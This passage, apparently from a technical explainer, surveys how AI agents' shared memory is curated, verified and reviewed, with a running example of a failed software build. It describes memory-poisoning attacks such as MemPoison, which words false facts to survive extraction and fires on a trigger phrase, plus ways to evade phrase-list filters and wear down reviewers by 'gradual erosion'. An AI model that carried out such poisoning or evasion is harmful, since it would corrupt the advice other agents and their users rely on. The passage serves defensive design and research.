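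A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an agent that checks it gets the right answer 70% of the time. If five agents check it independently and all find it true, the probability that it is true is:

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

If one agent checks the claim and four copy its answer, the probability stays at 0.7. The five reports can look identical to reports from five independent checks.

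Retrieving raw traces would automatically create duplicate copies of advice in the store. When a Birch agent retrieves a chunk that recommends clearing the package cache, the chunk becomes part of the new session's log. If the system saves that log too, the store holds the advice twice, and a few sessions later it may hold it five times. A rule that scored advice by counting repetitions would then give it a higher score, even if no agent had ever tested it.

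### How GovMem decides

Qi and colleagues propose a policy called GovMem, which runs as a separate agent and audits each candidate memory before it enters long-term storage. Suppose five Birch agents have logged that clearing the package cache fixes the build. GovMem would handle the claim in four steps:

1. It groups the five observations into one candidate. For each observation, it keeps details such as the source, the prompt, the event that led to it, the environment and how far the source can be trusted.
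2. It counts only independent support. If three agents had read the first agent's note, those four observations would count once. If the fifth agent had found the fix by itself, the candidate would have two independent sources.
3. It looks for counterevidence, such as a session in which clearing the cache didn't help. It also checks scope, since the fix may work for only one version of the package manager.
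4. It promotes the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person. Promotion here means making the candidate retrievable.

The second step depends on access to the original events. A summary stating that five agents confirmed the fix would hide that four of the reports came from one note. GovMem is separate from the agents that did the work, but it can still be misled by evidence that isn't independent. The paper describes the steps in words and gives no formula for weighing support, so another team would have to choose its own thresholds.

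### How GovMem performed

The evaluations use three main measures:

false promotion rate = wrongly promoted candidates / all promoted candidates

direct recall = good candidates promoted automatically / all good candidates

review burden = candidates sent to a person / all candidates

Together they show whether a rule is safe because it judges well or because it leaves most decisions to people.

The first evaluation used synthetic candidates, including true and false claims that agents had copied, outdated claims, hostile claims and claims applied outside their scope. The false promotion rate was 0.597 when counting repetitions, 0.625 when counting distinct sources and 0.040 with GovMem. GovMem also promoted 96% of the good candidates and sent 15.1% of all candidates to review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the benchmark around the signals GovMem uses, so a good score shows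 mainly that the mechanism works as intended.

The second evaluation used 120 candidates, which people labelled, from 79 recorded traces and reports from the researchers' own project. It compared GovMem with simpler rules and with GPT-5.5, which judged each candidate from information about its evidence:

| Rule | False promotion rate | Direct recall | Review burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 0.442 | 1.000 | 0 |
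| Check sources and scope | 0.371 | 0.985 | 0.042 |
| GovMem | 0.032 | 0.448 | 0.692 |
| Review all correlated evidence | 0.033 | 0.881 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.097 | 0.970 | 0.375 |

GovMem promoted 31 candidates, of which one was wrong. The rule that checked sources and scope promoted 105, of which 39 were wrong. But GovMem sent 83 of the 120 candidates to people for review and promoted fewer than half of the good ones by itself. It didn't reject any good candidates, so the useful lessons would survive if the firm had enough reviewers.

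A simpler rule was almost exactly as safe and needed less review. It sent every candidate whose evidence wasn't independent to a person and applied the check on sources and scope to the rest. A breakdown of 83 candidates suggests why this worked so well. Among the 46 with independent evidence, the check had a false promotion rate of only 0.049. GovMem promoted 16 of those 46 and sent 25 to review, so it held back many good memories from a group that was already fairly safe.

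GPT-5.5 needed the least review of the three safer methods but promoted seven wrong candidates out of 72. That many errors may be acceptable for tips on code style, but not for advice about package servers.

These rates are uncertain because the sample is small. On 35 candidates held back from development, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.375. It made only one mistake, so that rate must mean one wrong promotion out of nine. The rate for the check on sources and scope was 0.400, so GovMem was probably safer, but we can't tell by how much from this sample.

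The third and hardest evaluation used public traces from SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source coding agents. Qi and colleagues extracted 361 candidates after filtering out text that looked like boilerplate, then selected 133 for close human review. An earlier check had approved 11 of these as verified. GovMem's dependency rule had promoted 72 others, although they already looked suspicious, and the other 50 were borderline.

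In their final judgement, the reviewers found none of the 133 candidates safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 "verified" candidates, and marked the other 19 as needing further review. The supposed verification was mostly routine output from pytest, a testing tool, along with warnings, file listings, failed edits and the agent's own commentary. In the Birch trace, a "tests passed" line could similarly appear just after a failed fix if the tests never ran the package download.

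Two people labelled each candidate before they settled their differences, and they agreed on 78 of the 133, or 58.6%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The paper's value of 0.208 implies that chance alone would give about 48% agreement, so the reviewers agreed only a little more often than that. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and no candidate was one that both reviewers initially considered safe. The low κ therefore casts more doubt on the split between 114 and 19 than on the finding that no candidates were safe. It also means a firm can't assume two reviewers will apply the same standard.

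The researchers chose many of these candidates because they looked doubtful, so finding zero safe candidates out of 133 doesn't show how rarely coding traces contain useful lessons. The standard was also strict, since a safe candidate needed a clear scope, independent or verified support, and no strong counterexample. Still, people rejected all 11 "verified" candidates, which were the most promising in the pool.

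Qi and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They present GovMem as a way to diagnose bad memory writes, not as an efficient automatic writer, and they don't claim that it beats the simpler review rule. They also prepared 35 prompts to test whether wrongly promoted memories harm later work, but they haven't run that test. Their results support keeping unreviewed trace content out of memory more strongly than they support using GovMem.

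### What curation can lose

Summarizing a long trace is also risky. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the exact identifier or date a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. For Birch, the record "pin the package manager to an older version" is useless if it omits the version number.

Repeated rewriting can do more damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 grid puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated updates caused the damage.

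Another experiment on the same kind of puzzle varied what the model could do at each update:

| Memory after 400 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lessons that the model could rewrite | 43.2% |
| New lessons only, written with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| New lessons and deletions, but no editing | 64.0% |
| New lessons only, written without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Raw records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

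Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated problems together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the Birch example, "clear the cache after changing the package list" might become "clear the cache", and later "always clear the cache first". Using stronger models didn't fix the problem. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory in a similar test, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%.

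Raw logs also did well on more realistic tasks. In a simulated household, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with logs of earlier attempts in its prompt. With lessons distilled from such logs, it completed between 58% and 85%, depending on the method. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with one kind of distilled lesson, completing 74% of a set of app-based tasks, compared with 66% with all the logs.

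This is good evidence against constant rewriting, but the raw records in these tests were much safer than the Birch trace. The puzzle records, for instance, were problems paired with solutions. The experiments didn't include leaked keys or hostile web pages. They also didn't test retrieval from a large store, because the prompts contained every memory. Zhang and colleagues also accept that raw histories won't work long term because they grow without limit.

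*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in larger histories. Its benchmark asks 451 questions about particular websites, based on up to 500 records of agents using them. Many answers appear only in failed runs. The best system in the paper kept the records as files and had a coding agent search them, and it answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. The best existing method that retrieved chunks and notes scored 48.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5.4-mini ran the file search and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B managed memory for the other method. The file search was also slow, taking about two minutes per question.

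A test within one of their other systems is more informative because the model stayed the same. This system searched separate collections of raw excerpts, event descriptions and short procedural notes. On the smaller set of histories, removing the raw excerpts reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 42.3%, while removing the notes reduced it only to 57.9%. Accuracy fell most on questions about details such as page layouts. Accuracy on questions about how to complete a task, which are closer to what Birch's agents need, didn't fall on the smaller set but did on the larger one.

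Rules that demand repeated support also risk discarding useful lessons that are rare. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a model condensed its lessons into 12 well-written rules, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion by 2.9 points. The full set of 191 lessons raised it by 9.5 points, and 144 of them had come up only once. But Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 12 rules, so the right amount of detail may depend on the model.

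A lesson from one session can't have several independent sources. If the gateway rejected every such lesson, it would lose the Birch fix until other sessions had wasted time on the same fault. It would be better to test the fix by running the build from a clean start with and without it, which would give stronger evidence than agreement among five agents. Under Qi and colleagues' labelling rules, explicit verification can replace independent support.

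Old execution records can be very useful when the system checks them first. The memory system built by Xu and colleagues never alters a saved record. Before returning one, it checks whether later work has replaced the record and whether the relevant code has changed. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks, the memory system raised the share solved from 35.4% to 56.6%. A plain store of the same kind of records, without links between them or a map of the code, solved 32.1%, no better than having no added memory.

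On another benchmark, the plain store raised the share solved from 47.8% to 65.2%, so raw records can help even without checks. The experiments covered memory within one task, where all the records concerned the current job. A store that served Birch for a year would hold far more outdated and unrelated material, which should make the checks more valuable.

### Keeping the log as evidence

These findings favour keeping the raw trace but not treating it as advice. The gateway can save it in an append-only log, where programs can add entries but can't change or remove them. A smaller store holds the curated records, and ordinary searches cover only that store. For Birch, the log would show all three attempted fixes in order, and the curated record would identify the one that worked and the version it worked under.

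SSGM, the governance framework of Lam and colleagues, pairs an editable store of active memories with an unchangeable log of past events. A background process periodically compares the memories with the log and corrects any that have drifted from it. The log also lets the firm return to an earlier state if the agent's behaviour deteriorates.

Lam and colleagues define drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and that of an ideal, correct memory. Suppose each update adds at most ε of drift, and the system makes T updates. If it corrects the memory after every N updates, and each correction leaves a small residual error r, the limits are:

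without correction: drift ≤ T × ε

with correction: drift ≤ N × ε + r

Without correction, drift could reach 1 after 1,000 updates at ε = 0.001, and the similarity would then be zero. If the system corrected the memory every 50 updates, drift could not exceed 0.05 + r, however long the agent ran.

The result depends on the correction working, which the argument assumes. The puzzle experiments offer some support for this assumption, because lessons written in one pass from all the solutions stayed reliable. They also suggest that the system should write a fresh record from the log rather than ask a model to patch the old one. Cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether the correction worked, because reversing a fact may barely change the score.

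Treating the log as the source of truth, as SSGM does in practice, creates a further problem. The log accurately records that a web page advised Birch's agent to use an unknown server, but the advice is still bad. A correction process that treated everything in the log as true could restore a poisoned memory after someone had removed it.

Lam and colleagues haven't tested SSGM. They hypothesize that its controls will limit drift, that restricting reads by scope will reduce leakage, and that checking for contradictions will slow writes.

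*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, the closest design with test results. For each past run, WikiTrace stores up to three short lessons, an explanation of why the run succeeded or failed, and the raw trace. The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a task. Its prompt includes an instruction to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

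Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the sources available. Memory can also make an agent fail at something it could already do. The agent failed 6.5% of the tasks it had usually solved without memory when it had the lessons alone, and 4.5% when it also had access to the sources. The extra reading made each task cost 17% more.

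Not all of this gain came from reading the traces. In three of the five benchmarks, Lee and colleagues compared runs where the agent opened a source with runs where it didn't. The runs where it didn't still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than runs with lessons alone. The prompt may have made the agent more selective, since the agent reported using fewer lessons.

On the two benchmarks where the researchers separated failed runs from successful ones, the failed runs produced better lessons, and using both worked best. But agents that had only the lessons from failed runs, without the sources, failed more tasks that they could otherwise solve. This supports linking any warning about Birch's two failed fixes to the log of what happened. Lee and colleagues note, though, that a link lets the agent check a lesson but doesn't verify it.

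WikiTrace gives the agent the raw traces as read-only files. In the example firm, this would bring back the access key and the hostile instruction by another route. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) has a similar problem. It uses short distilled texts to find a past conversation and then returns the original, which preserves detail but gives the agent unfiltered text again.

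*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a log that would be easier to control because it is divided into fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and each summary links to the pages that support it. A gateway could keep those pages out of ordinary searches and release one only when an agent or reviewer needed to check a particular record. It would first check the caller's scope, remove secrets and mark any text from outside the firm. This would probably keep much of the benefit that Lee and colleagues measured, but their experiments didn't include such restrictions.

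The gateway should mask the access key before it saves the trace. Once the key is in an append-only log, the firm can't easily remove it, and every backup will contain a copy. Even with masking, the firm should replace the key, because the model has already seen it.

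## Turning a trace into a curated record

Even with its secrets masked, the log of the Birch session is too long and too mixed to serve as advice. Someone has to pick out the lesson and write it down briefly, and they may leave out a useful detail or include a false one. SAP, the business software company, has automated this step for coding agents on some of its own teams. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026), written by two SAP employees, describes the system as it ran in July.

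### SAP's pipeline, stage by stage

The pipeline doesn't read the trace itself. It watches a few designated files in which the coding assistant keeps notes on a project, so the assistant makes the first selection when it decides what to note. This keeps most of the log, including any printed keys, out of the pipeline, but a lesson that the assistant never writes down is lost. The stages are:

1. **Detect a change.** A hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, runs after every file edit and registers whether a memory file changed. A second hook runs when the assistant finishes its task.
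2. **Build a diff.** The second hook compares the memory files with a saved copy and extracts the changes, along with five lines of context on either side and the headings above them. It does this on the developer's machine, so SAP doesn't have to collect everyone's full notes.
3. **Obtain consent.** The developer has to approve the diff before the script sends it.
4. **Rewrite.** A language model discards changes with too little context and turns the rest into questions and answers, with examples and caveats where the notes contain them. It can merge changes, split them or produce nothing. Its instructions forbid claims that the captured text doesn't support.
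5. **Tag.** A model labels each record with the tools it concerns and the type of knowledge it contains.
6. **Scan.** A model runs rule-based checks for secrets, personal data, unsafe code, risky dependencies and dangerous commands, and compares the record with the diff. The pipeline then saves the record, saves a safer version or drops it. It has no quarantine, so nobody reviews a doubtful record before the pipeline drops it.
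7. **Check for duplicates.** A model compares the record with up to five similar ones that share a tag, then accepts it, clarifies it or rejects it.
8. **Score and store.** The pipeline gives the record a trust score from 0 to 10 and saves it.

The question-and-answer format is meant to help search. Developers usually describe a problem, while a diff describes a change, so the two may share few words. SAP embeds the question and the answer separately and gives the question 70% of the weight. A search can then match either a problem described in a developer's words or an error message that appears only in the answer.

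The trust score gives 2 points for a working example, 1 for caveats and up to 1 for being recent. Votes from agents add up to 4 points and votes from people up to 2. To stop a few early votes from dominating, the system multiplies each of these maximums by:

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of votes and R is the share that are positive. C is the positive share assumed before any votes, 0.5, and m is the weight of that assumption, which is 10 for agents' votes and 3 for people's. A new record with an example and caveats therefore starts at 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. In Dhanyamraju and Raghav's example, three upvotes from agents and one from a person raise it only to 7.71.

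The same damping protects bad records. If ten agents voted against that new record and none voted for it, its score would fall only from 7 to 6. The starting score depends entirely on format and age, so a false record with a neat example also gets a 7. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the score against success on later tasks, and that a memory that is wrong but not suspicious can circulate until enough people or agents vote it down.

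### What SAP has measured

By 22 July 2026, the pipeline had processed 900 contributions. Of these, 483 yielded 1,144 records, or 2.37 each on average, and the other 417 yielded none. SAP's logs don't show which stage stopped those 417. Developers who looked at some of them found that almost all repeated existing knowledge, but the paper doesn't give the number they examined. The pipeline may be good at removing repetition, but it may also be discarding useful corrections that resemble older records.

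Dhanyamraju and Raghav tested the scanning stage on 56 synthetic cases, of which 33 contained a risk and 23 were harmless. They ran the full set three times:

| Outcome | Risky cases (99 runs) | Harmless cases (69 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Handled as expected | 87 | 48 |
| Saved with a warning or change that the test didn't call for | 12 | 20 |
| Harmless record blocked | not applicable | 1 |
| Unsafe record accepted | 0 | not applicable |

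The paper labels the second row "cautious", which is misleading for the risky cases. In those 12 runs, the expected result was a blocked or rewritten record, but the scanner saved a version with a warning instead. The result of no unsafe acceptances therefore depends partly on counting a warning as adequate protection. A warning is weaker than a deletion because the model that reads the record may ignore the warning.

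The system's developers also wrote the cases and decided which outcomes were acceptable, so, as they point out, the test may miss the same problems the scanner does. There were only 33 distinct risky cases, so even if they were typical of real ones, a true failure rate as high as about 9% could still produce no failures. None of the cases specifically tested whether the scanner catches a claim that the diff doesn't support. The scanner took the same action in all three runs for only 37 of the 56 cases.

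SAP has reported how many records the pipeline produced, but it hasn't yet measured whether searches return the right ones or whether agents write better code with them.

### Writing the Birch record by hand

Suppose the Birch build failed with a checksum error under version 5.1 of the package manager and passed under version 5.0.3. The table uses SAP's main fields and adds three that the firm needs: scope, a condition for rechecking the record, and the record's approval status. Scope is needed because SAP's fields include the team a memory came from but not the projects that may read it.

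| Field | Birch record |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does the Birch build fail with a checksum error while downloading packages? |
| Answer | The build failed with package manager 5.1 and passed with 5.0.3. Set the version to 5.0.3 and rebuild. |
| Working example | The line in the build settings that sets the version to 5.0.3 |
| Caveats | Seen in one session. A longer download timeout and a new lock file did not help. |
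| Tags | Package manager; troubleshooting |
| Source | Session ID, relevant log entries, date, and the agent that ran the session |
| Scope | Tenant: the firm. Team: build. Project: birch. Agent: any. |
| Recheck when | The package manager or the build settings change |
| Status | Candidate, awaiting approval |

The record omits the access key because no later session should get a key from memory. If the build needs one, the record can name the entry in the firm's password vault. The record also omits download progress, routine warnings and the "tests passed" line because none of them helps to explain the fault. The evidence is that the build failed under one version and passed under the other.

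The record describes each failed fix in a few words in the caveats and leaves out the commands. This makes an agent less likely to run them again, and anyone who needs the details can find them in the log.

The instruction to use the unknown server doesn't belong in the record, even as a warning. A warning would put the server's address into future prompts, and a later rewrite might drop the "do not". The firm can ban the server in its security rules and keep the original instruction in the log, marked as outside text.

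The answer also avoids stating a cause. The session doesn't prove that version 5.1 is broken, because the package server might have recovered between the two attempts. A model acting as curator could easily make the mistake of writing that it is broken, since that broader claim sounds more useful.

### Checking claims against the live system

Some of these doubts are easy to settle by looking at the system the record describes. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested a curator that does this. The task agent can read memory but can't write to it. When it finishes, a second agent condenses the session, and a third, the curator, decides what to create, update or delete.

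In the basic version, the curator sees the session, the grade for the task and related memories. In the checked version, it also gets read-only access to the task's environment, such as a database or a set of documents. It proposes a record, looks up whatever is uncertain and then commits, narrows or drops the record.

One test asked 40 questions about a database with an unfamiliar structure, which changed without notice after question 20. GPT-5.4 filled all three roles. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five runs:

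| Memory | Questions answered correctly | Queries per question | Cost of the task agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% ± 4 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| Full record of past sessions | 61% ± 11 | 3.0 | $2.01 |
| Curated from sessions | 70% ± 16 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| Curated and checked | 73% ± 5 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

The pass rate was 73% with checking and 70% with ordinary curation, and the intervals overlap. The larger increase in the abstract, from 39% to 73%, compares checking with having no memory at all. The narrower interval with checking may mean that it makes results more consistent, though five runs are too few to be sure. The reported costs exclude the curator's own work, which the extra lookups probably make more expensive.

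Checking also did better in other tests. On 90 consulting tasks across six sets of documents, a score that rewarded correct answers and fewer tool calls was higher with checking in five of the six sets. The score was also higher with checking for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on a version of the database test in which the structure never changed. Overall, the evidence favours checking, but the extra benefit looks modest.

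The effect of checking is clearer in individual records. After the database changed, one unchecked record still contained an instruction to use a table that no longer existed, while a checked one named its replacement. Another unchecked record included a warning that a calculation gave the wrong answer, along with the right answer, but no explanation of how to get it. On one question, the agent needed nine queries with unchecked memory and two with checked memory. Suresh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how checking helps, so they don't show the typical benefit.

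For Birch, a curator with read-only access could confirm that the build settings specify version 5.0.3 and notice if someone later changed them. It couldn't confirm that the older version fixes the fault, because that requires running the build. A firm could add a disposable test environment for this. Suresh and colleagues' curator also had the grade for each task, and a firm will often have nothing as reliable.

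Their experiment didn't include any attacks. If the task agent has no write access, a hostile page can't make it save a memory directly, but the page's text still reaches the curator as part of the session. Checking could reveal a false claim about Birch's package server, provided the curator consulted the build settings and not the page that made the claim. Checking could also expose the curator to more hostile text, so its lookups should be limited to sources that outsiders can't edit.

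### Four gates instead of one

A record that passes the first check can do more damage later, when it moves from one agent's memory to a shared store. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places gates at four points in a system where several agents share memory. The first gate checks new writes, and the second checks what a search retrieves. The third controls whether a record moves from private to shared memory, and the fourth controls whether another agent may use a shared record.

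The first three gates use a risk score made from eight signals, such as a record's source, how it reached the store, and whether it contains commands or vouches for itself with words like "verified". Each signal runs from 0 to 1, and the score is their weighted sum:

risk = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

Here s is a signal and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the source and route together account for 0.44 of that. The system calculates the score from fixed phrase lists and the record's metadata, without a language model. The fourth gate only checks that the record is active and that the agent is within its scope.

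Suppose a web page states, without any command, that Birch's packages now come from a new server, and the system correctly labels the statement as external. Under the published rules, the source signal would be 0.85 and the route signal 0.18, and the signal for distrust of the agent that saved it would be 0.5 by default. The other signals would be zero:

0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.25

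This score is below the cutoffs for quarantine at writing (0.50), retrieval (0.48) and promotion (0.34), so the text analysis alone wouldn't stop the statement at any gate. But a separate rule blocks the promotion of anything labelled external, so the false record might mislead the agent that saved it but wouldn't spread to the others.

Xiong and colleagues compared all four gates with a version that filtered only at retrieval, using the same risk score. Three of the eight agents in each test were attackers. On tasks where the agents had to choose actions in apps, with a Gemma model, the results were:

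| Version | Tasks completed correctly | Harmed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval filter only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, without feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

A harmed output is one where an honest agent retrieved a poisoned memory and failed the task. The first two rows are good evidence for checking memories at more than one point. In a separate test, removing the promotion gate did more damage than removing any other gate. It cut the share of tasks completed correctly from 73.6% to 60.0%.

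The last row shows a serious limitation. After each task, the full system uses the benchmark's reference answers to check whether the agents succeeded. If they failed, it lowers its trust in the memories they used. Without this feedback, the four gates did little better than the retrieval filter, which still had the feedback. A firm gets comparable feedback when a build passes or fails, but not for most advice.

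The attackers also didn't know about the guard. Someone who had read the phrase lists could avoid the listed words, and someone who could forge a source label would defeat the strongest signals. Three patterns for suspicious commands in the lists also never match, because the code converts the text to lower case and then looks for capital letters. On one set of tool attacks, agents completed 60.5% of tasks correctly with the input filter PIGuard, against 33.3% with the four gates. Adding the gates to PIGuard improved its results on the two other benchmarks where Xiong and colleagues tried the combination, so a firm would probably do best with both.

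### How the order of checks can defeat them

A check can't help with a write that an earlier check has already rejected. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found this problem in MemClaw, the commercial service whose fetch operation leaked records. Before MemClaw saves a write, a duplicate filter rejects it if its embedding is too similar to that of an existing memory. After the save, a contradiction detector looks for two records that give different values for the same property of the same thing, then marks the older one as outdated.

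The test used 200 pairs of contradictory statements, or 400 writes. The duplicate filter rejected 206 of them before they reached the detector. Both statements passed the filter in only 90 pairs, and the detector handled all 90 correctly.

The 206 rejections overstate the problem to an unknown degree. Most involved text identical to something already stored, partly because the test program varied its wording little. The filter also rejected the first statement of a pair about as often as the second, which suggests many rejected statements matched other test text rather than the statement they contradicted. The researchers don't separate the two effects.

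The design is still flawed, because a correction usually looks like the record it corrects. Suppose a later version of the package manager fixes the checksum error, and an agent proposes the Birch record again with "5.2.1" in place of "5.0.3". A similarity filter could reject the new record as a duplicate and leave the old advice in force. The researchers propose running the contradiction detector first when a write has a clear subject, property and value, or making the duplicate filter more lenient for such writes.

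SAP's duplicate check should be less prone to this error, because a language model reads both records and could detect the changed number. But SAP's logs can't confirm this, because they don't record why contributions yielded nothing. The check also compares only records that share a tag, so a wrong tag could hide a duplicate.

The order of SAP's other stages creates two more risks. The server stores the approved diff before the scanner looks for secrets, so a key in the notes would already be on the server even if the scanner later removed it from the record. The duplicate check can also reword a record after the scan, so the pipeline can save text that the scanner hasn't examined.

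A safer order for Birch would be to mask secrets on the developer's machine before sending anything, and to set the scope before comparing the candidate with other records. The gateway would then check for contradictions, and then for duplicates. It would run the security scan last, on the exact text that a person will review for approval.

### An attack designed to survive curation

Rewriting protects against some attacks. But the *MemPoison* attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 (Gao and colleagues' paper has the same title) targets memory systems that extract and reword facts before saving them. The attacker words a false statement so that the extraction step treats it as an ordinary fact worth keeping. The statement has no effect until a later request contains a particular phrase.

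The researchers tried it on personal, medical and financial agents with the memory systems A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, planting one false memory in a single message. They compared it with versions of two older attacks, and with a store that saved every message unchanged:

| Attack | Success with unchanged text | Success with extracted memories |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 0–31% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 1–26% |
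| MemPoison | 92–99% | 77–95% |

Extraction weakened the older attacks considerably, because it dropped or broke up the text they relied on, but it did little against an attack designed with extraction in mind. Having a second model paraphrase both the candidate memories and the later requests didn't help much either, and that attack still succeeded 77–89% of the time. A filter that rejected unusual-looking text reduced the attack's success rate to 40% at its strictest setting, but it also removed so many legitimate memories that accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71%, compared with 86% at its most lenient setting.

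Results varied far more when the agent's own model decided what to save. Wang and colleagues tested this in HERMES, one of the two agents in MPBench, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when a separate memory system did the saving and the model only answered questions, with the attack succeeding 88% of the time. So it was fairly good at refusing to save the false memory but poor at resisting it once it was stored. The choice of model may therefore matter more for the curator than for the agent that reads the memories.

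Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's resistance to safety training, which is plausible, since such training teaches a model to refuse content like harmful medical advice. But a false version number or a new address for a package server doesn't look harmful, and the experiment doesn't test such cases. The 12% may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same model would protect Birch.

A curator usually selects text that is clear, specific and likely to be useful, and an attacker can write text like that. Telling the curator to stay faithful to its source doesn't solve this, because the source itself may be false. The curator needs information that the attacker didn't write, such as a reliable label for where each statement came from, the current build settings, or the result of a clean build.

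## Human approval of memory writes

A person who works on the project can supply some information that a curator lacks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a planted memory that gives the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. The memory contains no command and looks like a true one, so software that examines only the text cannot detect the error, but the account's owner could check the number in seconds.

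Someone who runs Birch's builds probably knows whether the project has changed its package server. They can also judge whether a fix applies only to Birch and whether the change it describes was authorized. If a developer switched Birch to a new server without the security team's agreement, the agent shouldn't treat that server as the project's standard.

A rule about who can request a memory could replace some of the human review. One prompt in *Hidden in Memory* allows the agent to save a memory only when the user asks for it in their own typed message, because a hostile document may end with text that imitates such a request. The rule works only if the model obeys it, and it doesn't help when a "Summarize with AI" button puts the request into the user's own message. It would also stop the agent from saving the Birch fix, because nobody asked it to. With a review queue, the agent can propose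 the fix and a person can decide whether to keep it.

### How memorywire holds a write for review

Munirathinam's memorywire includes such a queue. For the Birch fix, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the record and marks the request as needing approval.
2. memorywire saves the record with a "pending" marker. Searches skip every record that has this marker.
3. The review screen shows how the proposal differs from current memory. If an existing record recommends version 5.1 of the package manager, for example, the reviewer sees that the new one recommends 5.0.3.
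4. The reviewer approves the record, rejects it, merges it with an existing one or deletes an older record that it replaces.
5. Approval removes the marker, and only then can a search return the record. An audit log keeps the decision.

By default, memory writes don't need human approval. A firm can require approval for saving, deleting and merging memories, either by marking individual requests or through a policy rule. The policy rule is safer because an agent manipulated by a hostile page could leave its own request unmarked.

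Searching and expiry have no approval step. Expiry removes, archives or demotes memories that are old, unused or low in confidence, so an agent that could call it might delete the correct record of Birch's package server and leave a false one in place. Munirathinam also found that in three of the five supported memory systems, an expiry request with no conditions applies to every memory. The gateway should therefore run expiry on a schedule and not offer it to agents.

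An optional feature approves requests automatically once a reviewer has made the same decision a set number of times. This saves work, but an attacker could exploit it by first building up a record of approved writes. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes "gradual erosion", in which an agent makes harmless writes for a long time to build trust and then starts to add poisoned ones. If a reviewer had approved 20 accurate notes about package versions, the 21st might be approved without anyone reading it.

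### Who should decide

The person who approves a write could be the contributor whose session produced it, a maintainer of the project or the end user whom it affects. They know different things:

| Gate | What this person knows | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's consent | What happened in the session, and whether the text is private | Whether the lesson holds for the rest of the project |
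| Maintainer's review | The project's current settings, and who should see the record | Details of a session they took no part in |
| End user's confirmation, for risky items only | Their own contacts, payment details and preferences | Anything that the risk rules don't flag |

Contributor consent is the easiest kind of approval to add because the developer is already present. Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025) announces a version for its coding agent, which lists pending memories in the chat, where the developer can approve, edit or discard each one. At SAP, developers consent before a model rewrites their notes, so they agree to share the material but never approve the final record.

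A maintainer is a better judge of a record that colleagues will use. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), repository owners can review and delete the facts Copilot has stored about their repository. But Copilot is already using those facts when owners review them, so a false one could mislead the team before an owner noticed it.

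Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes asking the user only about risky memories. Faizan, a researcher at Forcepoint, places a scoring engine between the step that extracts memories and the store. It adds these points:

risk = 30 (asks the agent to remember or always do something) + 30 (names an unfamiliar contact, domain or vendor) + 40 (contradicts an existing memory) + 20 (changes a sensitive category)

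The sensitive categories include payment instructions, VPN settings, vendor information and security contacts. An unreliable source also counts against a memory, though Faizan gives no point value for it. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the engine keeps the old one and holds the new one until the user confirms it.

Suppose a web page states that Birch's packages come from a new server. If Birch's memory already names the correct server, the claim scores 30 + 40 = 70, the same as an example that Faizan classes as high risk. If Birch is a new project and its memory names no server, the claim scores only 30. A firm that builds software should therefore add package servers to the sensitive categories and require confirmation for these claims whatever their score.

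The cutoffs would also need testing. Faizan's proof-of-concept code uses a different set of rules that add 25 points each and blocks a memory at 50. The words "official" and "provider" each trigger a rule, so a record of the company's official travel provider would stay blocked even after the user confirmed it.

### What the reviewer has to see

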